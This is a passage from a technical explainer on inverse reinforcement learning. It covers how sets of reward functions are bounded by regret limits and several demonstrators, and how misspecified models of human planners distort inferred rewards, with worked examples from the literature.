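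Raising ε loosens the second condition, so the set can only grow. In the doctor's case, c can lie up to √(2ε) on either side of the observed threshold. An ε of 0.00125 allows a difference of 0.05, an ε of 0.005 allows 0.1, and an ε of 0.02 allows 0.2. Even a small allowance for mistakes admits quite different values of c, because a doctor who treats slightly too many patients loses very little.

A limit on regret does little to constrain the reward function unless the scale of rewards is fixed. If an observer divides every reward by 1,000, the regret shrinks by the same factor, and almost any reward function will satisfy the limit. Kim and colleagues therefore require all rewards to be at least 0 and to add up to 1. A reward that is the same for every action in every state still satisfies the limit because every action has zero regret under it, so the range for the advantage of A always includes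 zero, however small ε is.

To settle the sign, the observer needs to know that the person's choices do better than a coin toss. Suppose they do better by at least 0.05 per choice. The person chooses A 23 percentage points more often than a coin toss would, so A must be better by at least 0.05/0.23, or about 0.22. The advantage then lies between 0.22 and 0.74. Kim and colleagues show that such comparisons add more linear conditions to the set.

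### Adding a second demonstrator

A second doctor with the same c treats patients whose risk is above 35%, and also has an average loss within 0.005 of the minimum. This doctor's decisions fit any c from 0.25 to 0.45. Only values from 0.25 to 0.3 fit both doctors, so if risks are spread evenly, the best decision is uncertain for only 5% of patients. Neither doctor's threshold lies in that range, so the observer can tell that the first treats too many patients and the second too few, without having seen anyone make the best decisions.

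A second doctor doesn't always help. One with a threshold of 0.2 would add nothing, and neither would one with a threshold of 0.35 whose average loss could be up to 0.045 above the minimum, because any c from 0.05 to 0.65 would fit that doctor's choices. If the second doctor had a threshold of 0.45 and the original limit of 0.005, no value of c would fit both doctors' choices, so the observer would know that one of the limits was wrong or that the doctors wanted different things.

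*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies the same effect when one demonstrator is optimal and the others fall short by known amounts. It builds on work by Alberto Metelli and colleagues, who described the *feasible reward set* of an optimal demonstrator in 2021. Every reward function in this set combines potential shaping with a penalty on the actions that the demonstrator never takes. The data don't determine the size of these penalties, so if a racing driver never brakes early, the penalty for doing so could be small or large.

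Watching an amateur who brakes early can help an observer bound the penalty for doing so. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.9, so the penalty could be as large as 10. If the amateur always brakes early at a certain corner, and their total reward is known to be within 0.5 of the professional's, the penalty for braking early there is at most 0.5. If they brake early only a quarter of the time and pass the corner once, the penalty could be up to 2. The observer learns nothing more if the amateur drives exactly like the professional, or if the known limit on the amateur's shortfall in total reward is 10 or above. Lap times measure that shortfall only if speed is what drivers care about, which is part of what the observer is trying to infer.

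Kim and colleagues drop the assumption that one demonstrator is optimal and give a simple condition under which a new demonstrator shrinks the set of possible reward functions. Suppose the earlier demonstrators have used 10 state-action pairs between them. One reward function that fits them all gives 0.1 for each of these pairs and 0 for everything else, since they then earn the most possible at every step. A new demonstrator who spends 30% of their time on other pairs would earn only 0.07 on average, a regret of 0.03. An observer who knows that the new demonstrator's regret is below 0.03 can rule out this reward function. In general, the set shrinks if the known limit on the new demonstrator's regret is below α/n, where α is the share of time they spend on new pairs and n is the number of old ones. The set can also shrink when this condition fails.

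In a simulation, Kim and colleagues placed 20 portals in a 20-by-20 grid and created demonstrators who each knew how to use only one. They measured error as the regret that the truly best policy would have under the inferred reward. The average error fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with all 20. The error of a method based on softmax planning fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method treated the demonstrators' shared ignorance as a preference. To get a single reward function, Kim and colleagues picked the one in the set that most favoured the demonstrators over a much worse policy. Some of the improvement may come from this choice rather than from the limits on regret.

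An observer who sets ε too low can exclude the true reward without noticing, unless the set becomes empty. Kim and colleagues suggest that someone who doesn't know ε should start with a generous value and lower it while checking performance. That may work well in practice, but the observer can no longer be sure that the set contains the true reward.

### A single answer from several demonstrators

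Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, model each demonstrator's mistakes instead of assuming limits on regret. In their method, IRLEED, all demonstrators share one true reward function, but each adds a personal error to it and then acts with a personal amount of softmax noise. IRLEED fits the shared reward, the errors and the noise levels together to make the observed behaviour as probable as possible.

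Beliaev and Pedarsani report good results with both simulated and human demonstrators. They also prove that the true reward is one of the best-fitting rewards, but not the only one. Suppose one person acts as if A is better than B by 1, and another as if A is better by 3. A's true advantage could be 2, with errors of −1 and 1. It could also be −1, with errors of 2 and 4, in which case both people prefer the worse option. Behaviour depends only on the sum of the true reward and the error, so both explanations fit equally well.

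The computer's answer can depend on its starting point. Suppose both people have the same known amount of noise, and the computer adjusts the shared reward and the errors in equal steps, with the errors starting at 0. Under the update rules that Beliaev and Pedarsani derive, an estimate of the advantage that starts at 0 ends at 1.33, while one that starts at −7 ends at −1. If the observer instead assumes that each error is between −1.5 and 1.5, the true advantage must lie between 1.5 and 2.5. This range is less precise than a single number, but the observer can see which assumption produced it.

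Kim and colleagues prove that a related method can keep a fixed error even when the limits on regret would come arbitrarily close to the right answer. The method models each demonstrator with their own amount of noise but no error in the reward. It fits everyone's behaviour at once, so it tends to assign high rewards to whatever people do often, including their mistakes.

### Forecasts from a set of rewards

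Economists often want to predict what people would do under new conditions, which may not require knowing the exact reward function. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows that data can identify some of these predictions even when the data don't identify the reward function.

In the bus depot example, the manager replaces 10% of good engines and 50% of worn ones, and head office may pay an unknown credit for each worn engine. If head office adds a bonus of 1 for every replacement, the forecast is the same whatever the credit is. The possible reward functions differ only by potential shaping, which still cancels out because the bonus doesn't change how engines wear. *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models* (Norets and Tang, 2014) proves that this holds for any known amounts added to the rewards,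 but generally not for changes to the transition probabilities.

Suppose instead that the depot buys sturdier engines, which have only a 50% chance of wearing out during their next month of use. Now the credit matters:

| Credit for a worn engine | Forecast share of worn engines replaced |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64% |
| 1 | 56% |
| 1.61 | 50%, as before |
| 2 | 46% |

A manager who dislikes wear will replace worn engines more often, because a new engine stays good for longer. One who mainly wants the credit will replace them less often, because a new engine takes longer to become worth handing in. An observer who knows the credit is between 0 and 1 can predict that replacements will rise to between 56% and 64%. If the credit could be as high as 2, the observer can't predict whether replacements will rise or fall.

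Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, compute such ranges for larger problems. As with limits on regret, linear equations and inequalities describe the rewards that fit the data. The forecast isn't linear in the rewards, but it changes continuously with them, so the possible values of a single-number forecast form an interval. A computer only has to find the smallest and largest forecasts among the rewards that satisfy the conditions.

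In one of their simulations, a firm decides each period whether to operate in a market that may be small or large. The model has eight payoffs, and the firm's choices leave four of them undetermined. Economists usually fill this gap by assuming, among other things, that a firm gets nothing for its assets when it leaves. Kalouptsidi and colleagues use milder assumptions to forecast the effect of a subsidy that cuts the cost of entry by 20%:

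| Assumptions | Change in how often the firm operates, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Staying out is worth 0, variable profits are known, and entry and fixed costs are not negative | −12.4 to 0 |
| Also, larger markets pay at least as much, and entry costs more than one period's profit but pays off eventually | −12.4 to −3.4 |
| Also, the firm's assets have the same resale value in both kinds of market | −12.4 to −4.2 |

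The true change in the simulation was −6.4. The subsidy reduces activity because cheaper re-entry makes the firm more willing to leave. The assumptions in the second row determine the direction of the effect but not the payoffs. They also rule out a resale value of zero, which is the usual assumption.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues then applied the method to export subsidies for 64 Colombian knitwear producers. With assumptions like those in the second row, they estimated that each peso spent on subsidizing export revenue would generate about 15.1 pesos of exports, compared with 11.7 to 13.3 for fixed costs and 7.9 to 12.9 for entry. An earlier study had ranked the three subsidies in that order, but Kalouptsidi and colleagues found that the ranking depends on resale values being the same in all market conditions. Adding this assumption narrows the range for entry subsidies to between 8.9 and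 9.4. The 90% confidence interval still runs from 5.0 to 13.6, and most of this remaining uncertainty comes from the small sample.

These applications assume a known form of noise, usually softmax. Norets and Tang allow almost any noise distribution, as long as it is the same in every state. In each state, the distribution affects behaviour only through two numbers: the noise level at which the person switches actions and an average of the noise beyond that level. The observer therefore has a finite list of unknowns instead of a whole curve. Linear inequalities determine whether any distribution could produce these numbers, so the observer can test each candidate reward function or forecast with linear programming.

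Norets and Tang tried this on Rust's model of bus engines, using choice probabilities generated with softmax noise. When they assumed that payoffs followed a linear formula, values five times larger than the true ones still fit. Without the formula, some payoffs that fit differed from the true ones by a factor of more than a thousand. Yet the ranges for behaviour under changed conditions were narrow in most states. The results could therefore be used with some confidence to forecast behaviour, but the payoffs are too uncertain for a machine to use in trading off engine wear against another goal. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* offers a less extreme test, which limits how far the noise distribution may differ from the assumed one.

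### Choosing when the decision is open

Sometimes an observer has to choose before the range is narrow enough to show which option is better. One cautious rule is to pick the option with the highest worst-case value. If d lies between 0.4 and 0.9, A is worth between 1.8 and 2.8 and B is worth 2, so an observer following this rule picks B. Choosing B avoids a possible loss of 0.2 but gives up a possible gain of 0.8.

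The rule has a further problem when the observer infers rewards from choices. Choices usually reveal only differences in reward, so the rule's recommendation can depend on which option the observer arbitrarily assigns a value of 0. If the observer assigns 0 to B, the value of A lies between −0.2 and 0.8, and the rule picks B. If the observer assigns 0 to A, the value of B lies between −0.8 and 0.2, and the rule picks A.

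*Minimax regret* avoids this by comparing the options directly and choosing the one whose largest possible regret is smallest. The largest possible regret is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, so the choice is A. An observer who randomizes can lower the largest expected regret to 0.16 by choosing A 80% of the time. The expected regret is then the same whether A is better by 0.8 (20% × 0.8) or B is better by 0.2 (80% × 0.2). The coin toss between the maximizer and the minimizer followed the same rule, in a case where the two possible regrets were equal.

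Both rules give the most extreme members of the set great influence, however implausible they are. Suppose the observer is nearly certain that d is at least 0.4 but can't rule out that the person ignores the future completely. The advantage of A now ranges from −1 to 0.8, and minimax regret without randomizing switches to B. If d could be anything from 0 to 1, minimax regret does no better than a coin toss, so a machine that guards against every reward it can't rule out may have no useful advice.

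A Bayesian observer instead assigns a probability to each value of d. If all values from 0.4 to 0.9 are equally likely, the expected advantage of A is 0.3. Adding a one in a thousand chance that d = 0 lowers it only to 0.299, so this implausible case no longer determines whether A is preferred.

But the answer now depends on the prior. Every value of d in the set fits the choices equally well, so observing more choices would not change the relative probabilities of these values, whereas in most statistical problems the prior matters less as data accumulate. Norets and Tang, who use Bayesian methods because these methods work well with many unknowns, warn that this dependence needs careful attention.

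Even a prior that seems to express complete ignorance can determine the recommendation. Suppose B's payoff arrives after two weeks and the person discounts each week by the same factor. If an observer's prior is uniform between 0 and 1 over the two-week weight d, A and B have the same expected worth. If it is uniform over the one-week weight instead, B is better by 1/3 on average, and if it is uniform over the four-week weight, A is better by 1/3. Because A's advantage is 2d − 1, only the average of d matters for this choice, so observers with very different priors will all recommend A if their averages are above 0.5.

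## How much a wrong model of the demonstrator distorts the reward

Any planner an observer assumes will be wrong to some degree, because nobody has a complete theory of how people turn what they want into actions. How much the error distorts the inferred reward depends on its kind as well as its size.

In the A/B example, the person mistakenly gives later payoffs a weight of only 0.25. An observer who assumes the person gives them full weight infers that A is worth 3 instead of 1.5, and the person loses 0.5 per choice by following the resulting advice. If the true weight were 0.9, the observer would still overestimate A's worth, at 3 instead of 2.8, but would be right to recommend A, so the person would lose nothing. The error in u is always twice the error in d, but the loss is zero until the true weight falls below 0.5.

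### Which mistakes are harmless

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out which errors an observer can make about the demonstrator's planner without inferring the wrong reward. The observer assumes one planner while the demonstrator uses another. Given unlimited data, the observer finds a reward function that would produce the observed policy under the assumed planner. The assumed planner is *robust* to the error if this reward function is equivalent to the true one, whatever the true one is. Robustness also requires that the assumed planner can produce every policy the true planner can, and that the observer would find an equivalent reward function if the assumption were correct.

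Two reward functions are weakly equivalent if they have the same best policies, and strictly equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. Strict equivalence matters when a machine can't find the best policy and has to use a good one instead.

| Assumed planner | Errors that leave the best policies correct | Errors that leave the ranking of all policies correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
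| Boltzmann-rational (plans as if all later choices will be perfect) | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong noise level |
| Maximum-entropy (allows for its own later noise) | Any that act like swapping the true reward for one with the same best policies | A wrong noise level |

An observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator infers that the most frequent action in each state is the best one. This inference is correct for anyone whose mistakes are less common than their good choices, even if the mistakes don't follow the softmax formula. It fails when the most common choice is a mistake, as in the A/B example, where the person picks the worse option 73% of the time.

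A wrong model of the demonstrator can more easily change the ranking of policies than the choice of the best one. Suppose three treatments are worth 3, 2 and 0, and a physician gives the first to 80% of patients and each of the others to 10%. With σ = 1, the observer infers that the second and third treatments are equally good, both 2.08 worse than the first. A machine that optimized this reward would correctly give everyone the first treatment. But it would rate giving half the patients the first treatment and half the third above giving everyone the second, even though the true averages are 1.5 and 2.

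A wrong noise level doesn't change the ranking, because it multiplies all the inferred differences by the same number. This holds even if the true noise level depends on the reward function, but not if it depends on the state. Suppose people who rate a language model's answers have σ = 1 for short answers, which they read carefully, and σ = 3 for long ones, which they skim. A reward difference of 1 between two short answers gives log-odds of 1, while a difference of 1.5 between two long answers gives log-odds of only 0.5. A developer who assumes σ = 1 for all answers will still identify the better answer in each pair, but will wrongly conclude that the short answers differ more in reward.

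But when the observer is correcting a known bias, the option to recommend can depend on the noise level, as with the person who chose more carelessly in a second task.

An observer who assumes that the demonstrator is optimal cannot treat any choice as a mistake. If the demonstrator chooses A 73% of the time and B 27% of the time, the observer has to conclude that A and B are equally good.

Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy demonstrators leave the same ambiguity in the reward, but mistaking one for the other can lead an observer to infer the wrong reward. Suppose one shop sells a single cake worth 1 and another sells three cakes worth 0.5 each. A maximum-entropy demonstrator with σ = 1 gets a bonus for unpredictability, which makes the second shop worth 0.5 + log 3, or about 1.6, so they go there about 65% of the time. An observer who assumed they were Boltzmann-rational would wrongly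 infer that the second shop has the better cake.

### Wrong discount factors and transition probabilities

None of these assumed planners is robust to any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, under either standard of equivalence. Skalse and Abate prove this for a much wider class of planners. Any planner whose behaviour stays the same under ordinary potential shaping is not robust to a wrong discount factor, as long as actions have some effect on what happens next. Their result should therefore also apply to most planners learned from data.

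Suppose a traveller can go straight to a city or stop at a village on the way. We add 0.9X to the reward for reaching the village and subtract X from the reward for the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two changes cancel, so the traveller behaves the same way for every X. With a discount factor of 0.89, stopping at the village gains the traveller an extra 0.01X. If X is 1,000, the gain is 10, which could outweigh everything else the traveller cares about.

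Errors in the transition probabilities cause a similar problem when rewards depend on where an action leads. For example, a robot that tries to move right on a slippery grid might go right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If both give the negative of these rewards for the matching moves to the left, they produce identical behaviour on the slippery grid. But on a grid where the robot never slips, the first rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

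Skalse and Abate show that even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities can greatly distort the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, for identical rankings of policies, to 1, for opposite ones. However close the assumed values are to the true ones, the error in the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. If two opposite reward functions produce the same behaviour, any reward function inferred from that behaviour must be at least 0.5 away from one of them.

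These theorems allow shaping of any size, so a small error can be multiplied by an enormous reward. An anchor action prevents this. In the bus depot, the anchor is replacing an engine, which has a reward of 0. If the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9, the inferred reward for running a good engine changes from 3.65 to 3.63, and for a worn one from 1.45 to 1.43. The inferred penalty for wear doesn't change. In this case, a slightly wrong discount factor barely affects the inferred rewards if the anchor is correct.

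Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards can help, for instance by excluding rewards that depend on the next state. But the restriction has to be true of the demonstrator, and it doesn't by itself make a planner robust. Knowing that some true rewards are unlikely doesn't help much, because for every true reward function, another one produces the same behaviour but has a very different ranking once the discount factor or the transition probabilities change.

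### Small errors in behaviour

Skalse and Abate prove when a planner is good enough for inferring the reward if its predictions are always close to what the demonstrator does. This holds exactly when reward functions that are far apart always lead to policies that are far apart. No planner that responds continuously to changes in the reward meets this condition on the scale they use to measure distance.

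A slightly wrong model of the demonstrator can distort the inferred reward when the demonstrator hardly cares which option they get. If A is better than B by 0.01, a softmax demonstrator with σ = 1 picks A 50.25% of the time, and if A is worse by 0.01, 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the predicted behaviour is therefore enough to reverse the inferred preference. Requiring all reward functions to have a minimum size doesn't exclude such cases, because a large amount of shaping can make a reward function large without making the demonstrator care more about the choice.

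Such a person loses only 0.01 per choice by following bad advice. The error still counts as the largest possible because Skalse and Abate measure distance with a *STARC metric*, which removes shaping and then rescales every reward function to the same length. The metric gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, but only as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies.

### When the error in the reward stays bounded

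Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Their observer describes the reward with a few parameters and picks the values that make the recorded choices most probable. They measure error in the assumed planner by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average logarithm of how much more probable the demonstrator's choices are under the true planner than under the assumed one. They measure error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

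If actions can vary continuously, then for any assumed planner and any finite set of recorded choices, there is a true planner that differs from the assumed one by as little as you like but makes the squared error in the reward exceed half of the largest possible value. This holds even though the recorded actions are the ones the demonstrator was most likely to take.

In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. The reward has a parameter θ, and the person should favour low numbers when θ is near 0 and high numbers when it is near 1. Now suppose that a person with θ below 0.001 picks numbers extremely close to 0.95 a billion times more often than they should. If the interval around 0.95 is narrow enough, its total probability remains tiny, so the planner has hardly changed. But if the one recorded choice is 0.95, the observer infers that θ is close to 1, though it is actually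 below 0.001.

Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk has to coincide exactly with the recorded data. They rule it out by assuming that both planners are *strongly log-concave*. This means that if you plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameters, the curve bends downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least some number c. If making chocolate more rewarding has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, making it more rewarding still can't bring them back to vanilla. Under this assumption,

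average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

where both averages follow the demonstrator's actual behaviour.

The A/B example satisfies the condition if u must lie between 1 and 3. When the true d is 0.9 and the observer assumes 1, the squared error in u is 0.04, close to the formula's upper bound of 0.046. When the true d is 0.25, the squared error is 2.25 and the bound is 7.3, which is uninformative because the squared error can't exceed 4 in that range.

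Hong and colleagues also limit the KL divergence that particular biases can cause. If the demonstrator's discount factor is δ₁ and the observer assumes δ₂, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |δ₁ − δ₂| / ((1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂))

The limit shrinks in proportion to the error, but it can be large even when the error is small. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the limit is 7.3. To reach it, a softmax planner would have to assign the demonstrator's typical choices probabilities more than a thousand times too low.

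### Why the two analyses differ in mood

Skalse and Abate find that any error in the discount factor can make the inferred reward badly wrong, while Hong and colleagues find that a small error does limited harm. Both results hold, but under different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one set of reward parameters fits the demonstrator best, which rules out the reward shaping that Skalse and Abate's result depends on. They also average over the demonstrator's likely behaviour under one true reward, whereas Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that holds for every possible true reward.

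The measures of error differ too, as the A/B example shows:

| True d | Assumed d | Squared error in u | STARC distance | Loss per choice from the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.0016 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2.25 | 1 | 0.5 |

The third row has the lowest squared error, although it gives the wrong advice. Its STARC distance is no smaller than the fourth row's, although its advice is far less harmful, so neither measure can replace the last column.

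Skalse and Abate criticize the squared distance because very different reward functions can be close by that measure, and similar ones can be far apart. They also object that a unique best-fitting reward is rare in practice and that nobody has shown when strong log-concavity should hold. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where strong log-concavity fails. Hong and colleagues chose to measure the parameters instead of the regret because an observer usually doesn't know where a machine will use the reward, and some environments magnify small disagreements. Their bound therefore doesn't limit how badly a machine could perform in a new environment.

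### Simulated biases and ten real players

Hong and colleagues tested how quickly errors in the inferred reward grow as the observer's model of the demonstrator gets worse. They used small grids with lava, a distant goal and a nearer stopping point worth 1, and the observer had to infer the goal's reward. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated this risk and headed for the goal when stopping would have been wiser. Others discounted the future too steeply and stopped too soon. In three versions of the grid, a small divergence between the demonstrator's planner and the one the observer assumed always came with a small error in the reward, and the error grew less than proportionally to the divergence.

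The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward was the horizontal position of the pad. The simulated demonstrators either misjudged how strongly the engines push or had not finished learning the game.

To test real biases, researchers recorded ten people playing a landing game and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed near-perfect play inferred the wrong location for the landing pad. The researchers then made the assumed model of the players more accurate by gradually mixing in more of the imitation policy, and the error in the inferred reward fell.

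This is encouraging, but the experiment made improvement easy. Mixing the correct planner into the assumed one moves it directly towards the truth, whereas a researcher who adds one bias to a model may still leave out another that had cancelled its effect. The reward also had only one unknown number, so the observer couldn't explain the demonstrator's mistakes by inferring a different goal.

### Assuming too much rationality

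Even if a demonstrator's only flaw is softmax noise, the observer has to decide how much noise to assume. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues compared a fixed default noise level with one estimated from four tasks where the observer knew the reward, using five responses per task. They then inferred an unknown reward from five more responses. With very noisy simulated demonstrators, the estimated level gave much lower regret than the default and almost the same regret as the true level.

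Overestimating the demonstrator's rationality did more harm than underestimating it. If a demonstrator slips and picks the worse of two options whose rewards differ by 1, the probability of this choice under the true reward is 27% when the rationality parameter β is 1. The probability falls to 0.7% at β = 5 and to less than 0.01% at β = 10, so a single slip nearly rules out the true reward. A lower β makes the observer less confident and leaves more reward functions plausible.

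This is consistent with the theorem that a wrong noise level is harmless, because the theorem assumes unlimited data and rewards that can take any scale. Ghosal and colleagues had a few responses and a fixed list of 1,000 candidate rewards, so the observer couldn't compensate for a wrong β by rescaling.

The noise level also affects which type of feedback is most informative. Demonstrations gave the most information when the simulated people were fairly rational, but comparisons between two options gave more when the people's choices were very noisy, because the observer could leave out options that would reveal little.

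### Treating a bias as noise

Observers often hope that a softmax planner with plenty of noise will be close enough for a biased demonstrator. To test such hopes, researchers need precise versions of the biases. The imperfect planners that Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan built in 2021 for *Human irrationality* provide them. Each one alters the *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of a state for a perfect planner:

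V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′|s, a) [r(s, a) + δV(s′)]

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. Lowering δ makes the demonstrator short-sighted. Multiplying each outcome's probability by exp(τ × the outcome's value), then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1, makes the demonstrator optimistic if τ is positive and pessimistic if it is negative. With τ = 2, a demonstrator facing two equally likely outcomes worth 1 and 0 believes the better one has an 88% chance. Replacing the expression in square brackets with the larger of r(s, a) and (1 − α)r(s, a) + αV(s′) makes the demonstrator judge an experience mostly by its most intense moment.

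Ghosal and colleagues gave an observer demonstrations with each of these biases. Estimating the noise level helped with short-sightedness and with the focus on intense moments, but not with optimism. For short-sighted demonstrators, the best-fitting noise level was similar whatever their reward, so an estimate from one task carried over to the next. For optimists, it varied with the reward, and no softmax planner closely matched the behaviour of the most extreme optimists.

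Fitting the demonstrations well did not guarantee that the observer would infer the reward accurately. With a discount factor of 0.1, a softmax planner matched the demonstrations closely and needed about the same noise level in every task. The observer who assumed this planner still did worse at inferring the reward than one who knew the bias, because many different rewards fit the demonstrations almost equally well.

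In a test, seven people gave demonstrations with deliberately slippery controls and answered simple comparison questions. Estimating the noise level improved inference from the demonstrations but made no difference to inference from the comparisons, where people made few mistakes. The sample is too small to show how large the benefit would be for people in general.

Chan and colleagues found that a wrong model of the bias can cause large errors in the reward, and that the errors shrink as the model improves. According to Hong and colleagues, Chan's group also found that an observer who knows the type of bias can sometimes learn more from a biased demonstrator than from a perfect one.

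Someone can eat a snack here or walk to a restaurant for a better meal. A person who values both at their full worth will walk to the restaurant however far it is, so an observer learns only that the meal is better. Another person wrongly discounts the meal by 10% of its remaining value for each minute of walking. They go to the restaurant if it is up to six minutes away and choose the snack if it is seven or more. An observer who knows about the 10% discount can conclude that the meal is worth between 1.9 and 2.1 times as much as the snack. An observer who assumes 5% will conclude from the same choices that it is worth only 1.4 times as much.

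### Options that people never had

The observer can also be wrong about what the demonstrator was able to do. Steinhardt and Evans point out that an observer who wrongly thinks someone could have taken an action may infer that the person strongly wanted to avoid it. In 2020, Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan showed that such errors can have catastrophic consequences.

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of research on how people travel and organize their days, notes that a model may infer, for example, that someone likes staying at home when they actually lack childcare or transport they can use.

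Suppose a parent cannot go out on half of all days because they have no childcare, and goes out on 80% of the other days. The log-odds of going out on those days are 1.39, so the parent strongly prefers to go out. An observer who thinks the parent is always free to go out sees them do so on 40% of days, calculates log-odds of −0.41, and concludes that they prefer to stay in. The observer would also predict that free childcare every day would change nothing, when it would double the number of days on which the parent goes out. The observer would make these mistakes even if the softmax formula described the parent's choices perfectly.

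Researchers who study route choice face this problem because a road network contains a vast number of possible paths and nobody records which ones a driver considered. Tran and colleagues warn that leaving out relevant paths can bias the estimates.

### Accurate predictions from a wrong reward

Checking predictions may not reveal these mistakes, because a wrong reward can still predict behavior well. Tran and colleagues describe a parent who avoids a toll road on the way to work. The parent may dislike the toll, have to reach school by a fixed time, lack a car or not know about the road. There may also be heavy traffic or a gap in the GPS record. A flexible reward function can reproduce the same journeys whichever explanation is true, but a lower toll would affect the journeys differently in each case.

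Their review finds that recent models can predict daily schedules from phone records and travel surveys. The studies have not yet shown that the inferred rewards would stay the same after a major change in land use, households or access to transport. Testing on held-out journeys from the same city can't settle this, because the inferred rewards may depend on conditions that those journeys share with the training data.

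False beliefs and forgetfulness can mislead an observer in the same way. In examples by Steinhardt and Evans, someone who walks to a café that has already closed may seem to have wanted a walk, and someone who keeps forgetting their passwords may seem to enjoy resetting them.

More data can make an observer who assumes the wrong planner more confident in a false conclusion. In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last one. A rational person would do it on the first day or not at all. An observer who assumes softmax noise becomes more confident with each day of delay that Alice doesn't care about the task, and is very confident after six days. When she finally does it, this observer attributes all of her behaviour to noise and returns almost to their initial beliefs. An observer who allows for the possibility that Alice discounts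 hyperbolically never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

Steinhardt and Evans caution that the better explanation may not make better predictions, even eventually. They note that language models that largely ignored grammar predicted words better for a long time than models built on grammatical structure. They suggest that observers give more weight to predictions closely tied to the reward. For Alice, the most informative prediction is whether she will finish the task on the final day, but that day is only one of the nine that count equally toward overall accuracy.

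## When an inferred reward is safe to optimize hard

A slightly wrong reward function can still predict people's behaviour well, because the people keep acting on the true one. But when a machine uses the inferred reward to choose its own actions, nothing corrects the error, and the machine may select exactly those policies that the error causes it to overrate.

*Optimizing hard* means searching a wide set of policies, in circumstances the demonstrator never faced, for the one that the inferred reward ranks highest. Hard optimization has worked well in chess, where the reward is known (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw). Rawat and Rust recount how machines trained on this reward through self-play became stronger than any human. Researchers use IRL to try to infer a reward for tasks such as scrambling an egg, where nobody knows how to write one down. The chess reward is correct even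 in positions that no human has ever reached, but the observer has checked an inferred reward only against what the demonstrator did.

The more plans a machine searches, the more likely it is to pick one that the inferred reward wrongly favors. Suppose one plan in a thousand has a flaw that the inferred reward scores so highly that the plan outranks every sound one. A machine that picks the top-scoring plan from 10 random ones has a 1% chance of picking a flawed one. With 1,000 plans the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is over 99.99%.

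A machine doesn't need the exact reward function. Skalse and colleagues call ambiguity harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer for that use. If the machine can find the best policy, the reward functions only have to agree on which policy that is; otherwise, they should agree on the order of all policies. So the data have to determine how the available policies rank in the environment where the machine will act.

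### How a harmless ambiguity becomes costly

Potential shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged in the demonstrator's own environment, but not necessarily in another. Suppose a demonstrator starts in state 0. Action a gives a reward of 1 and leads to state 1, while action b gives a reward of 0 and leads to state 2. In both end states the reward is always 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

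Shaping the reward with a potential of 2 in state 2 and 0 elsewhere gives action b a reward of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and every step in state 2 a reward of 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2. The −0.2 rewards have a present value of −1.8, so the total return from b is still 0 and a is still better by 1. No demonstration in this environment could show which of the two reward functions is true.

Suppose the machine works in a building where b leads to state 1 instead. The shaped reward still gives 1.8 for b, but the machine never enters state 2, where a penalty would have offset it. The machine therefore prefers b by 0.8 and misses the reward of 1 it would have received for a.

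The mistake occurs whenever the potential of state 2 exceeds that of state 1 by more than about 1.11, and the demonstrations do not limit this difference. The problem is worse if rewards can also depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned reward could then have any expected value for every action whose consequences have changed.

### What the data settle without the reward

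As long as the environment stays the same, a machine can compare policies without knowing the true reward. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) use the logarithm of a softmax demonstrator's policy as a stand-in for the reward in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. They prove that the stand-in gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, including ones the demonstrator never followed, because it shifts the value of every policy by the same amount. They also show how to calculate confidence intervals for these differences. For example, if a hospital stops offering one treatment, an observer can estimate how a physician would adapt and how much the physician would lose.

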